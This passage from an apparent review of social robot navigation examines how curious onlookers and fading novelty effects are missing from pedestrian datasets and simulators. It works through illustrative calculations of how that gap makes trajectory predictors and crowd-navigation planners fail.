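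The flat result may have several causes. Twenty of the 32 participants were already familiar with mobile robots, and everyone knew a robot was coming. Five passes may also have been too few. Most importantly, a comfort rating does not measure whether someone slows down to look. *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect*, about a robot that recommended wine in a small supermarket, found that customers' behaviour gave a very different picture of the robot than their survey answers did.

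Studies in schools have observed children for longer. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (2024) summarises one study in which children responded less socially to robot tutors over repeated sessions, and another in which children became more bored with the robots in their schools. Koay and colleagues cite a peer-tutor robot as evidence that novelty, measured by how often people interact with the robot, can wear off quickly. These findings fit a fading novelty effect, but a child who stops talking to a robot tutor may still step into the path of a moving robot.

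People's opinions of a robot can change direction as they get used to it. In a trial that placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months, users' evaluations fell at first and rose again later. A study that stopped after the first few weeks would have recorded only the fall.

### Robots that stay while the people change

A robot can spend years in a place and still be new to most of the people it meets. Brown and colleagues describe airport cleaning robots that mop the floors every day but meet passengers only in one-off encounters. Passengers know nothing about the particular robot, so they have to rely on general expectations. The cleaning staff who work alongside the robots know them well, so familiarity varies widely among people on the same floor.

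Museums are probably similar. Mavrogiannis and colleagues report that the tour-guide robots RHINO and MINERVA served thousands of tour requests over several weeks. Presumably most visitors were seeing the robot for the first time. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) write in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that people who meet a robot briefly and only once are "commonplace" in public deployments.

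Robots can also become familiar in a place where many visitors have never met one. Someone arriving for the first time may have seen a similar robot elsewhere, heard about this one, or noticed that nobody else is looking at it. *Robovie as a Mascot* describes a Japanese shopping mall where researchers had been testing a humanoid robot called Robovie for three years. Interviews and observations showed that visitors had come to associate the robot with its location. People who think of a robot as part of the mall may be less surprised by it, even the first time they come near it.

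These processes are hard to separate without knowing who has seen the robot before. In Seoul, some people in the quieter district still stopped to watch after a year of deliveries. They could have been visitors, residents seeing the robots for the first time, or regulars who enjoyed watching them. Only the regulars would be evidence that people stay interested after the robots become familiar.

### How the mix of passers-by sets the share of onlookers

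A simple calculation shows how much the mix matters. Let *f* be the share of passes made by people for whom the robot is new. If a share *s*<sub>new</sub> of newcomers become onlookers, and a share *s*<sub>used</sub> of people who are used to the robot do, then the overall share is

$$s = f\, s_{\text{new}} + (1 - f)\, s_{\text{used}}$$

Suppose 20% of newcomers stop, slow down or approach the robot, compared with 2% of people who are used to it. These numbers and the values of *f* below are invented for illustration. On the first day the robot is new to everyone, so *f* is 100% everywhere.

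| Place | Newcomers' share of passes after six months | Onlookers on the first day | Onlookers after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Commuter station | 30% | 20% | 7.4% |
| Museum | 85% | 20% | 17.3% |

Individuals adapt in the same way in all three places, but the museum robot has nearly as many onlookers in its sixth month as on its first day. The advice to let the novelty pass before collecting data works for the office, but following it in the museum would exclude from the data behaviour that the robot will keep encountering.

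The share of people who stop to watch the robot can also change even if nobody's habits do. If holiday traffic raises the proportion of newcomers at the station from 30% to 60%, the share of onlookers rises from 7.4% to 12.8%. An engineer who saw only this overall share might mistakenly conclude that the robot had become more interesting.

If people in the area get used to robots, *s*<sub>new</sub> falls as well, because most newcomers have seen robots elsewhere. For example, if after some years only 8% of newcomers stop, the share of museum visitors who stop drops to 7.1%, even though most of them are still new to this particular robot.

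How fast people adapt depends on how often they meet the robot, as well as how long it has been there. Suppose a person's chance of becoming an onlooker starts at 20%, and the part above 2% halves with each encounter. Over the first six encounters, the chances are 20%, 11%, 6.5%, 4.3%, 3.1% and 2.6%. An office worker who passes the robot twice a day has her sixth encounter on the third day, while someone who comes once a month has hers after five months and may have forgotten the first by then.

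### Why robot-encounter data ages

Data on encounters with a robot therefore describes people at a particular stage of getting used to it. Under the halving rule, the office worker's average chance of stopping is 15.5% on Monday and about 2% on Friday. Her average over the whole first week is 5.6%, which matches neither day. In the sixth month, a predictor trained on that week's data would predict nearly three times as many stops as she makes.

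This is a concept shift that happens after the researchers have collected the right kind of data. A robot that predicts too many onlookers will probably slow down or leave room for people who were going to walk on, which mostly wastes time. Predicting too few seems worse. If a company collects data in the office after six months and uses it in the museum, its robot will meet about seven times as many onlookers as it predicts.

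*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) reviews research on large displays, virtual-reality teaching and other interactive technology, and reports that novelty effects are strongest just after people first encounter a technology or after someone modifies it. Giving a robot a new body shell or sound could therefore bring back some of the onlookers. Faults might also have an effect, since people in the six-week trial at the Hertfordshire house showed signs of preferring slightly more distance in sessions when the robot malfunctioned. The group was too small to be sure.

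Familiarity could also create behaviour that the first week's data doesn't contain. People who pass the robot regularly and have learned that it always stops may cut in front of it without hesitating, and children may get better at games that depend on its sensors. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that people eventually go back to walking as they did before the robot arrived.

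### The missing measurements

None of the studies above recorded the walking paths of the same pedestrians around a robot from its first week to its sixth month. Such measurements seem to be missing from the published work, or very rare. According to *But where are you going*, a paper on mobile robots in industry, most studies of human-robot interaction last less than an hour.

Some field experiments do measure how often people stop, but only for short periods. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a conversational robot in a bedding shop and used video to follow people from passing by to buying something. Over 12 days, they alternated between no robot, a robot alone and a robot with a display fixture. People stopped more often when the robot was there. Alternating the conditions makes it less likely that a general change in trade explains the difference, but 12 days is too short to show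 whether the extra stopping lasts.

The fall in the novelty effect should be easiest to see in workplaces, where the same people pass the same robot every day. The review *Long-term interactions with social robots* (2025) lists workplaces among the settings that long-term studies have neglected. *But where are you going* gives a reason why results from public places can't simply be applied to workplaces. Members of the public can leave if they dislike a nearby robot, but some employees have to work beside one. So if fewer people avoid a robot in a public square after six months, some who once avoided it may have got used to it, and others may be taking another street.

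Telling these apart requires knowing which pedestrians have come back, and *PeRoI*'s track numbers don't show that. Recognising people across months would also raise privacy problems. A simpler first step would be to record two corridors, one used mostly by regulars and the other mostly by newcomers, in the robot's first and sixth months, keeping the same camera in each corridor. This would show whether the share of onlookers falls where most people are regulars and stays up where most are newcomers, without following any individual.

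## What the training data and simulators leave out

A model can learn how people respond to a robot only if some of the people in its training data could see one. The most widely used recordings contain no robot. Recordings made around robots have become more common, but onlookers are hard to find in them. Most simulators used to train navigation policies have no onlookers.

### Recordings from above

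The ETH, UCY and Stanford Drone datasets are human-only. *SiT Dataset* (Bae, Kim and colleagues) notes that they were filmed from rooftops, buildings or hovering drones and captured no interaction between people and robots.

Recording pedestrians for longer does not help if no robot is present. *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compares its new dataset with fifteen earlier ones, six of which have no robot. One of those six covers four months outdoors, and another covers 41 days indoors.

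The other nine do include a robot, but researchers have mostly not trained predictors on them. According to *TBD Pedestrian Data Collection* (Wang, Sato and colleagues, 2023), almost all trajectory predictors have been trained and tuned on ETH/UCY.

### Recordings with a robot in the scene

The table shows what the main datasets contain.

| Data | Robot in the scene | Could people react to it? | What the labels record |
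|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, UCY, Stanford Drone | None | No | People's positions |
| JRDB | One, remote-controlled | Yes | People's positions |
| SCAND | Two, remote-controlled, with the operator walking behind | Yes | Twelve kinds of situation, but not people's positions |
| SiT | One, remote-controlled | Yes | Positions and types of road user |
| TBD | A cart or robotic suitcase pushed by a person | Only to a person pushing something | People's positions |
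| Bi3 | Two, self-driving, in laboratories | Yes, while doing a task | Positions, plus questionnaires |

Bi3 is the only dataset in the table in which people met a robot that was steering itself. Stratton and colleagues recorded 74 participants, in pairs, for 10.5 hours in Ann Arbor and Toulouse. Each pair built towers by carrying blocks between workstations on a floor 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove between the same workstations at up to 0.3 m/s. The layout made people cross the robot's path constantly, which rarely happens in public recordings.

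The participants had little opportunity to become onlookers, though. They heard a briefing, did a practice trial with the robot standing still, and had towers to finish. The researchers also told them that the robot was monitoring their progress, which explained why it was there. Stratton and colleagues wanted this control because uncontrolled influences on people in public places can skew a model's training. The study produced good data on how busy people share a tight space with a robot they expect, but this has little to do with how a stranger in a shopping mall behaves around a robot.

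### How many tracks a robot influenced

*PeRoI* counts the tracks that a robot influenced in three datasets: none of 750 in ETH, 28 of 1,786 in JRDB (1.6%) and 3,071 of 18,669 in its own data (16.5%). The paper uses this count to show what its dataset adds, and it doesn't explain how it chose which JRDB tracks to include.

The *PeRoI* paper also seems to use a looser standard for its own data. A robot recorded all of JRDB, yet only 28 tracks count as influenced. In the *PeRoI* data, nearly every track with a robot present counts, even those labelled neutral. Counting only approach and avoidance would leave about 1,080 tracks, or 5.8% of the total.

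The figure of 28 may also be too low. The median walking speed in JRDB is only 0.25 m/s, and the team suggests this is partly because the nearby robot makes people cautious and causes them to stop often. If so, the robot influenced far more than 28 people.

The ETH figure is certainly zero because no robot was present. The JRDB figure suggests that clear reactions are rare or hard to identify. If only one track in 64 shows a reaction, learning to forecast reactions does very little to reduce the average error a predictor is trained to keep low.

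### How onlookers disappear from the data

These recordings probably include some onlookers who aren't marked as such. SiT's labels give each person a box, a type and an identity number, so someone who has stopped to watch the robot is labelled the same way as someone waiting to cross the road. The SiT recordings are also split into 20-second scenes, so a person who watches for longer can appear motionless for a whole scene, without being shown arriving or leaving.

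For the *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues drove two robots 25 miles around a Texas campus, partly near the football stadium on game days. They tagged each drive using twelve labels that describe the robot's situation, such as "Overtaking" and "Crossing Stationary Queue". "Narrow Doorway", where the robot waits for someone to open the door, comes closest to describing a response to the robot. None of the labels covers people who gather around it.

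A predictor that takes the robot's position as input can learn from onlookers even if no one has labelled them. SCAND also records the operator's joystick commands, so a policy trained by imitation could copy how the operator drove around onlookers. But without labels, researchers can't easily count these examples or measure a model's errors on them separately.

Filters remove other onlookers. The *PeRoI* team deleted lingering and circling tracks. Wang and colleagues kept stationary people in their data, but their separate score for moving pedestrians includes only those who cover at least 1 metre during the forecast. Someone who walks at 1.4 m/s for half a second and then stops to look covers 0.7 metres, so this score excludes her, even though a predictor would probably have forecast that she would keep walking.

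The score for all pedestrians includes someone who stops to watch the robot, but averages her with people who were sitting or chatting throughout. When Wang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, a neural-network predictor trained on ETH/UCY, on their own recordings, its average displacement error (ADE) over all pedestrians fell from 0.27 m to 0.16 m, but its ADE for moving pedestrians rose from 0.35 m to 0.43 m. People who stay where they are lower the average error, and neither score isolates the people who change from walking to standing.

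The robot's operator may also affect how passers-by react. In SCAND, the operator walked about two metres behind the robot at all times. Passers-by who see a person with a joystick know who is controlling the robot and may lose interest, or they may feel safer about coming close, as the participants in Chonkar and colleagues' hallway did when someone held the robot on a leash. Karnan and colleagues did not measure the operator's effect.

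Bae and colleagues had their robot's operator follow social norms, avoid collisions and respect personal space. An experienced operator probably steers away early when a small crowd starts to form, so the recordings will contain few of the situations in which a self-driving robot gets stuck.

### Pushing a cart instead of driving a robot

Wang and colleagues went further and tried to prevent curiosity, because they were concerned that curious people might block a robot or move in other "unnatural" ways. They filmed a large indoor atrium from above while, in some sessions, someone pushed a cart carrying cameras through the crowd. In later sessions, someone pushed a robotic suitcase with its computer and batteries hidden inside. Pushing by hand gave them better control of the path, made the recording safer and reduced the novelty effect.

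One advantage of the method is that the cameras on the cart record the crowd from about a robot's viewpoint, where people block one another from view, while the overhead cameras record where everyone is. People walk past as they would past anyone with a suitcase, so researchers studying how pedestrians avoid each other at close range get many examples without spectators gathering around the cart. The suitcase comes from research on guiding blind people. These are the right reactions to record for a robot that looks like luggage and always travels with a person.

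The method does not capture how people behave around a robot travelling alone, because the people in the atrium were reacting to a person, who could make eye contact, step aside or apologise. A predictor trained on these tracks may learn how much room people leave for someone with a suitcase, but it cannot learn how many of them would stop for a machine moving by itself.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the cart reduced curiosity, without measuring the effect. Their data would allow a partial check, because the cart or suitcase was recording for 264 of the 759 minutes and they filmed the rest in the same atrium without it. If people walked the same way with and without it, the disguise worked. Measuring how much curiosity the disguise avoided would require a third set of sessions with an undisguised robot.

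### Simulated people who ignore the robot

Simulators could fill the gap, because a programmer can make simulated people do anything, but many researchers make them ignore the robot. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this prevents the policy from becoming extremely aggressive and forcing everyone to yield. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) gives a similar reason. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 simulated people still cross a space 12 metres square without reacting to the robot.

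A policy trained this way learns that nobody will make room for it, so it has to find gaps and keep clear of people's paths. This caution is probably safe in a real corridor. But the policy also learns that getting out of someone's path is enough, because a simulated person walks on towards her own goal once the robot moves a metre to the side. A curious person turns and follows the robot, and the training includes no examples of moving aside failing in this way.

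Some of these simulators include people who stand still. The 2024 paper can place several of them among the walkers, either scattered or in rows. They stand still for the whole run, whatever the robot does, so the robot can treat them as fixed obstacles. An onlooker, however, was walking a moment ago and may start walking again, possibly towards the robot.

### Simulated people who give way

Simulators can also let simulated people see the robot and avoid it. Chen and colleagues call this setting more realistic, because the robot and the people affect each other. But people who follow ORCA keep correcting for whatever the robot fails to do, so if it does nothing to avoid them, they end up doing nearly all the avoiding. Reinforcement learning can then teach the robot to drive straight at its goal, because it arrives sooner and incurs little penalty.

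Sigal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that shows how easy such crowds are to navigate. A simulated robot that headed straight for its goal, and stopped whenever someone came too close, got there faster than robots using ORCA. The same rule could fail completely with an onlooker, who comes close to look at the robot and may keep standing there after it stops, so that it can't move on.

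Sigal and colleagues made their simulated crowds more varied by mixing pedestrians who follow ORCA with others who follow the social force model. This gives the policy more than one style of avoidance to learn from, but neither model simulates people who want to be near the robot.

### Replayed recordings

Researchers can also put a simulated robot into a recording of real pedestrians, as SocNavBench, a tool for testing navigation software, does. *HuNavSim* (Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues, 2023) identifies its main drawback: the recorded people don't react to the robot, which makes a realistic test difficult.

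Replays use the paths of real pedestrians, including hesitations and changes of mind that formulas miss. But the people in a replay don't react to the robot, so a policy trained or tuned on replays learns to treat people much as it would in a simulator where they ignore it. Its test scores may understate its performance, because a real person would often have stepped aside, or overstate it, because nobody in a replay comes over to look at the robot.

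Replaying recordings of people encountering robots would not solve this. Suppose a recorded pedestrian walked up to a parked robot and stood in front of it for a minute. In the replay, she walks to the same spot and stands there, even if the simulated robot is ten metres away. Because she doesn't react to the simulated robot, the policy can't learn what attracts her or what makes her leave.

### Why the onlooker is missing, and two exceptions

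In the usual simulators, each person has a goal and a rule for avoiding collisions. These simulated people either treat the robot as something to avoid or don't respond to it at all. Researchers chose between these two options mainly to keep navigation policies from forcing people out of the way, a problem that doesn't involve people who want to approach the robot. Replays of recorded pedestrians also lack such people, because the pedestrians in them never saw a robot.

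Some simulators do include people who react to the robot. Shiomi and colleagues' 2011 mall simulator included onlookers, and so does HuNavSim. HuNavSim's users can choose people who treat the robot as another pedestrian or as an obstacle, or people who are "surprised", "curious", "scared" or "threatening". A surprised person stops and turns to face the robot. A curious person abandons their goal, walks slowly towards the robot and loses interest after 30 seconds by default. A threatening person keeps walking in front of the robot for 40 seconds. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues write that developers and existing simulators mostly ignore such reactions.

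Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tested three hand-written planners with one regular, one curious and one threatening person in the scene. The planner that used the social force model to predict people's movements did worst with the threatening person. It spent 58% of the time within her intimate space, compared with 45% and 53% for the others, and let her get within 15 cm. They observe that this planner was more likely to bring the robot almost to a stop, which makes it easy to block.

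These simulated people follow scripts with durations that the programmers picked, so testing a planner with them can reveal a weakness but not how often it would matter. A team that trained a policy on them would also have to decide how many curious people to include, and the mall and campus counts suggest very different numbers.

### Whether human-only data is the right target

Wang and colleagues defend leaving onlookers out. They accept that people will be curious about robots at first, but expect that "curiosity effects will die down in the long term". On this view, a model trained on today's onlookers learns reactions that will fade, and human-only data is closer to how people will eventually behave.

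The defence is strongest when the robot is meant to imitate the data. *Towards Rich, Portable, and Large-Scale Pedestrian Data Collection* (Wang, Biswas and colleagues), the first paper on the cart, describes a common assumption that pedestrians are experts at moving through crowds. A robot that copies an expert should copy someone who is going somewhere, and an onlooker standing in the middle of a corridor is a poor example. But a predictor has to forecast what the people around the robot will do, whether or not the robot should do the same.

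Some evidence suggests that human-only training can be good enough for that job. One of the five systems in the Bi3 trials used a predictor trained on a single UCY scene, and it received the most positive comments and the fewest negative ones. But its ratings were mixed. Participants in Toulouse rated it lowest for discomfort and highest for competence, while those in Ann Arbor did the reverse. The differences were small compared with the spread between individuals, and in Toulouse a system that assumed people would keep walking at the same velocity scored almost as well. The trials had no onlookers in the room, so they couldn't test the case that human-only data leaves out.

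As a claim about prediction, the defence depends partly on people's curiosity fading where the robot works, which is more plausible in an office than in a museum. Wang and colleagues expect this to happen but don't cite measurements of it.

The other assumption is that people who are used to a robot treat it as they treat each other. Daulatabad (2024), in *Learning Strategies For Successful Crowd Navigation*, considers it very unlikely that behaviour between people would carry over to robots, and argues for learning from actual encounters with them. She gives no measurements either, but people avoided the robots in Bonn and still handled the delivery robots in Seoul after a year of service, which supports her view.

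Even if everyone eventually stopped watching the robot, human-only data would not show how people move around a robot they are used to. That would require recordings made after months of exposure, and a company's robot would still have to navigate during the first weeks, when the most people are likely to stop and look.

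## How prediction and planning go wrong when people stop to watch

A predictor trained on human-only data will forecast that the visitor in the mall corridor keeps walking. When she stops, the robot briefly plans around a position she never reaches. It then has to deal with someone who may stay where she is, follow it, or be joined by others. Researchers have seen some of this in public places, and the rest is inferred from how the software works.

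### The corridor case in numbers

Nobody recorded this encounter, but measured values are enough to work through it. The robot drives at 0.7 m/s, the preferred speed of Shiomi and colleagues' mall robot. The visitor walks towards it at 1.3 m/s, close to the average in their corridor. They start 10 m apart on nearly the same line, and she stops 2.38 m from the robot, the average distance for people in the mall who stopped to observe it.

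The gap shrinks by 2 m every second, so she stops after about 3.8 seconds. Three seconds later, a forecast that extends her track is wrong by 3.9 m and places her behind the robot, when she is still standing in front of it. If the robot neither brakes nor steers, it reaches her position 3.4 seconds after she stops.

The error measured in a test depends on when the forecast begins. A 4.8-second forecast made when she and the robot are 10 m apart covers only the first second after she stops. Its average displacement error is 0.19 m, which is lower than Al-Tawil and colleagues' average for scenes without a robot. The same kind of forecast made when she stops has an average error of 3.4 m and a final error of 6.2 m.

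The mall robot would probably not have hit her. Its tracking and computing took 0.35 seconds, so it would roll 0.25 m before braking. If it could brake as hard as its maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s², it would roll another 0.41 m and stop about 1.7 m from her. People who walked up to talk stopped closer, 0.89 m away on average, so a robot that kept its speed until they stopped would end up about 0.24 m from them, measured between centres. In their simulations, Shiomi and colleagues counted anything under 0.3 m as a collision.

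So a forecast error of nearly 4 m does not have to cause an accident, provided the robot keeps tracking people and checks each movement before making it. Shiomi and colleagues' robot checked 1.5 seconds ahead, about the time it needed to react and stop. A robot with a slower sensor, a higher speed or no separate check would have less protection against a bad forecast.

The forecast also takes time to adjust after she stops. Suppose a predictor averages her speed over the 3.2 seconds it observes. After she has stood still for one second, its estimate is still 0.9 m/s. A predictor that used only the latest step would adjust within half a second, but it would also treat every short hesitation as a stop. Learned predictors presumably fall in between.

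Some training choices make standing still harder to forecast. In *Predicting Responses to a Robot's Future Motion using Generative Recurrent Neural Networks*, Eiffert and Sukkarieh (2019) trained one version of their predictor giving stationary individuals a fifth of the weight of moving ones, because their recordings contained so many stationary individuals that the model could otherwise learn to forecast no movement. This weighting is sensible for the average case, but it reduces the penalty for failing to predict that someone will stop.

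A model that predicts where people will stop can still fail to predict that they will stop near the robot to watch it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) built a predictor for a university cafeteria. They measured where patrons lingered, grouped those spots into a fixed set of goals that roughly matched the food stations, and predicted that each person would walk from one goal to another. An onlooker's goal is the robot, which no fixed set of places can include because it moves.

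### How a small share of onlookers affects the error

The average error in use depends on how many of the people around the robot are onlookers. If *q* is their share, then

$$E_{\text{use}} = (1 - q)\,E_{\text{walk}} + q\,E_{\text{look}}$$

where *E*<sub>walk</sub> is the average error for ordinary walkers and *E*<sub>look</sub> is the average error for onlookers. Take 0.29 m for the first, from Al-Tawil and colleagues, and 3.4 m for the second, from the forecast made as the visitor stops. With the mall's 26% of people who stopped to observe, the average error is 1.1 m. With 2%, it is 0.35 m. Both figures are on the high side, because forecasts made earlier or later in the encounter are less wrong.

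At 2%, onlookers add only 6 cm to the average, which a development team could easily put down to a noisier camera. It is more useful to ask how often the robot meets an onlooker at all. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of ten passers-by is an onlooker is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{10}$$

A group of ten has about a 95% chance of including at least one person for whom the forecast fails badly if such people make up 26% of pedestrians, and about an 18% chance if they make up 2%.

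But people who walk together don't decide independently. If the ten passers-by are five couples, and partners always stop together, the chances fall to 78% and 10%. The robot then meets onlookers less often but in pairs, which block more of a corridor than one person does.

### When a person does not give way

Many planners count on the other person to do part of the avoiding. ORCA fixes that part at half. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, proposed a more flexible method, which Trautman and colleagues later tested in the cafeteria. It gives each person, and also the robot, a probability distribution over whole paths, based on their movements so far. It then multiplies these distributions by a factor that makes a combination of paths less probable if any two of them come close:

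$$\psi = \prod_{\tau}\prod_{i<j}\left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)/2h^2}\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance between *i* and *j* at a future time *τ*, *h* sets the safety margin, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 and changes little when two paths stay far apart, but drops to 1 − *α* if they meet. The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths for everyone, and the robot takes the first step of its path in that combination.

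When the visitor and the robot are on the same line, the most probable combination of paths usually has both of them swerving a little, because two small swerves are more likely than one large one. The robot's plan therefore depends on her stepping aside. If she stands still to watch, the robot has too little clearance, just as it would with ORCA, and by the time it replans it is closer to her.

*Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) also uses a joint model of this kind, but trains it on recordings of pedestrians so that the robot's movements look more natural. This assumes that people will make room for the robot as they do for each other. Someone walking to a shop may do this, but an onlooker has no reason to get past the robot and may already have the best view from where she is standing.

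There is some direct evidence that planners can fail with people who do not give way. Trautman and colleagues also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, a close relative of ORCA, in the cafeteria. The robot behaved erratically and did not respond to a lone person walking straight at it. They blamed noisy tracking, but added that people don't choose their velocities in the set way the method assumes. Making the method less aggressive did not solve the problem.

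Some planners depend on pedestrians to cooperate, which shows when they are tested on replayed recordings, where pedestrians can't react to the robot. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) report that one of their own planners had no collisions in a pedestrian simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on the ETH recordings. Chen and colleagues' learned policy, which had no collisions in its own simulator, was also unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings. Trautman and Patel attribute the difference between simulation and recordings to "overly flexible simulated humans".

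People in a replay never make room for the robot. Most real pedestrians do, but someone who has stopped in front of the robot may not. Nobody in those recordings was watching a robot, though, so applying these results to onlookers is an inference.

### When a person follows the robot

A robot can steer around someone who stays put or continues on their way, but this fails if the person wants to remain in front of it. The man in the mall apparently wanted to, as he kept approaching after the robot had turned away from him.

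Trautman and colleagues saw a longer version of this in the cafeteria. When someone blocked their robot, it stopped moving forward but kept turning and replanning until it found a free path. During one run, a patron started inspecting the robot while its software was still starting up. In what Trautman and colleagues call the "robot dance", the robot turned on the spot to find a way out, and the patron noticed and moved with it to stay in front.

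The patron could easily keep blocking the robot, because someone standing 1 m from a robot that turns 30 degrees per second has to walk at only about 0.5 m/s to stay in front of it. The planner treats each new heading as free until she steps into it, because its forecast doesn't account for her moving in response to the robot's turn. A planner that predicts people will move out of the robot's way will do even worse.

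This differs from the "reciprocal dance" that Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe, in which a robot fails to predict a person's movement and surprises her, and she reacts unpredictably. That back-and-forth is short because both want to get past, whereas an onlooker who is enjoying herself can keep it up for as long as she likes.

Children have deliberately blocked a robot's path. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, researchers sent a remotely operated robot around an Osaka shopping complex. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside and, if they didn't, moved off in the opposite direction. Children still blocked it, particularly in groups without an adult. Because the robot was remotely operated, these incidents are better evidence about children's behavior than about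 any planner, but they suggest that turning away is not enough to stop the blocking.

Researchers have observed people following and blocking robots in at least three places, but none of these accounts gives a rate that an engineer could use for *q*.

### When a ring of people leaves no path

A few onlookers standing together can leave the robot without a clear path. Trautman and Krause described a related failure, the freezing robot problem, in 2010. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. According to *Frozone* (2020), the robot may then stop completely or swing back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to its goal.

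One cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead the planner looks. A cautious planner avoids everywhere a person might be, so the area it avoids grows too. Suppose two people stand with 1.8 m of free floor between them, and the robot is 0.6 m wide. If the area the planner reserves for each person widens by 0.3 m per second on every side, the predicted gap shrinks by 0.6 m per second and is too narrow after two seconds. At 0.7 m/s the robot covers 1.4 m in that time, so it rejects the gap if it is further away than that, even though both people are standing still.

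A more accurate predictor would help in this example, but it would not remove the problem in a dense crowd. In slides for their 2020 paper, Trautman and Patel present the argument as a lower bound on the cost of a trip:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{f^{R}} J\left(f^{R} \mid z_{1:T}\right)\right]$$

Here *f*<sup>R</sup> is the robot's path, *J* is its cost, including the risk of collision, and *z*<sub>1:T</sub> is everything the robot will have observed by the end of the trip. The expression is the average cost of the best path for a robot that knew in advance how everyone would move. A robot that has to forecast cannot achieve a lower average cost. If people are packed closely and the planner treats their paths as fixed, there may be no free path even with perfect knowledge, so this lower bound is high.

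Trautman and Krause argue that people's paths are not fixed, because pedestrians make room for each other. A planner that accounts for this can steer the robot towards a gap that doesn't exist yet. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also argues that without a model of cooperation, even perfect forecasts of individuals cannot prevent freezing.

The cafeteria tests support this for a lunchtime crowd. Trautman and colleagues completed 488 runs, with several planners and human operators, in which a robot crossed 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, at which point an operator stopped the robot. A planner that did not account for cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19%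 of 108 runs for one that did.

The planner that ignored cooperation had trouble finding a path through the crowd, so it tried to creep along the walls. The robot could not steer accurately enough to do this safely. A third, simpler planner only drove straight ahead and slowed down for people. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward.

These results don't show what happens when people gather around a robot to watch it. The patrons wanted food, so they had somewhere else to go and could easily open a gap. Onlookers may step back when the robot moves, or they may move with it. Trautman and colleagues did not count onlookers or separate the runs in which people were watching the robot from those in which they were just in the way.

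A small group can form a closed ring around a robot. If people and robot are each 0.6 m wide, five people standing 0.89 m from the robot leave no gap it can fit through. At 2.38 m, it takes thirteen people to close the ring. Walls reduce the number further, so three people spread across a 4 m corridor are enough to block it. A planner that requires extra clearance will stop for fewer people.

A robot inside such a ring has no free path for the moment, so stopping is the correct short-term decision. The mistake came earlier, when the robot drove into a forming crowd because it had predicted that everyone would keep walking. Shiomi and colleagues report that people did surround their robots. It is an inference that training only on human pedestrians makes a robot more likely to end up surrounded.

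A robot may avoid freezing by taking more risks. Trautman and Patel found that on replayed ETH recordings, where the pedestrians don't make room for the robot, one learned policy froze, while Chen and colleagues' policy kept moving but collided too often for them to consider deploying it.

### When a stopped robot draws more people

A stopped robot's behaviour can affect how many people gather around it. In *Will I bother here?*, Kidokoro, Kanda and colleagues note that a robot working among pedestrians can attract a crowd and cause congestion in narrow spaces. If the congestion stops the robot, more people walk past while it stands there, and some may stop too.

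The robot's hesitation may add to this. Trautman and colleagues point out that a completely stopped robot confuses people, because they can't tell whether it is switched off or waiting for them. The passengers in the airport clips seem to have stopped for much the same reason.

A small model shows how strongly such a loop could act. Let *a* be the number of people who walk past per minute, *T* the number of minutes an onlooker stays, *s*<sub>0</sub> the share who would stop if nobody else were watching, and *k* the amount by which each onlooker already there raises that share. The average number of onlookers *N* then satisfies

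$$N = aT\,(s_0 + kN), \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{aT\,s_0}{1 - aTk}$$

On the busy street from before, 50 people pass per minute and 2% of them stop for one minute each. Without the loop (*k* = 0), there is one onlooker on average. If each onlooker raises the share who stop by one percentage point, there are two. At 1.5 points there are four, and at 2 points the formula no longer has a solution, so the crowd grows until people lose interest or run out of space. A longer stay has a similar effect, because *T* appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

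These values of *k* are invented, and none of the studies above measured *k*. Some evidence suggests that the loop can be weak or absent. Most people walked past Yu and colleagues' delivery robot in its first days, even when it was stuck. Shiomi and colleagues' robot completed 27 trips along the mall corridor at low crowd densities. At the highest of these densities, 0.03 people per square metre, the robot took about twice the ideal time, but Shiomi and colleagues do not report that it ever got stuck in a growing crowd.

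There is some evidence that people gather around robots, that crowds hold robots up, and that a robot that halts can make people stop and look. It is still an inference that these effects form a loop, in which a robot stops for onlookers and attracts more of them by stopping. The loop seems most plausible for a conspicuous robot in a narrow, busy place where people have time to spare.

People have to notice a robot before they can make room for it, but making it more noticeable probably also attracts more onlookers. The cafeteria robot started out as a camera on a mobile base with a laptop on top, and patrons hardly noticed it once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers therefore built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Patrons responded well to the changes.

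### Why more recordings of people alone do not help

Training on more human-only data can reduce the error for ordinary walkers, but it does not train the model to reduce *E*<sub>look</sub>, because *q*, the share of onlookers, is zero in that data. Even if a huge set of recordings reduced the first error to zero, the average error in use would still be about 0.9 m at the mall's share of 26%, all of it from onlookers.

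Training on thousands more recordings of people who walk straight and keep going could make things slightly worse, because the predictor would become more confident that the next person will do the same. If the planner leaves less room around people when the predictor is more confident, the robot will be closer to a visitor when she stops. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

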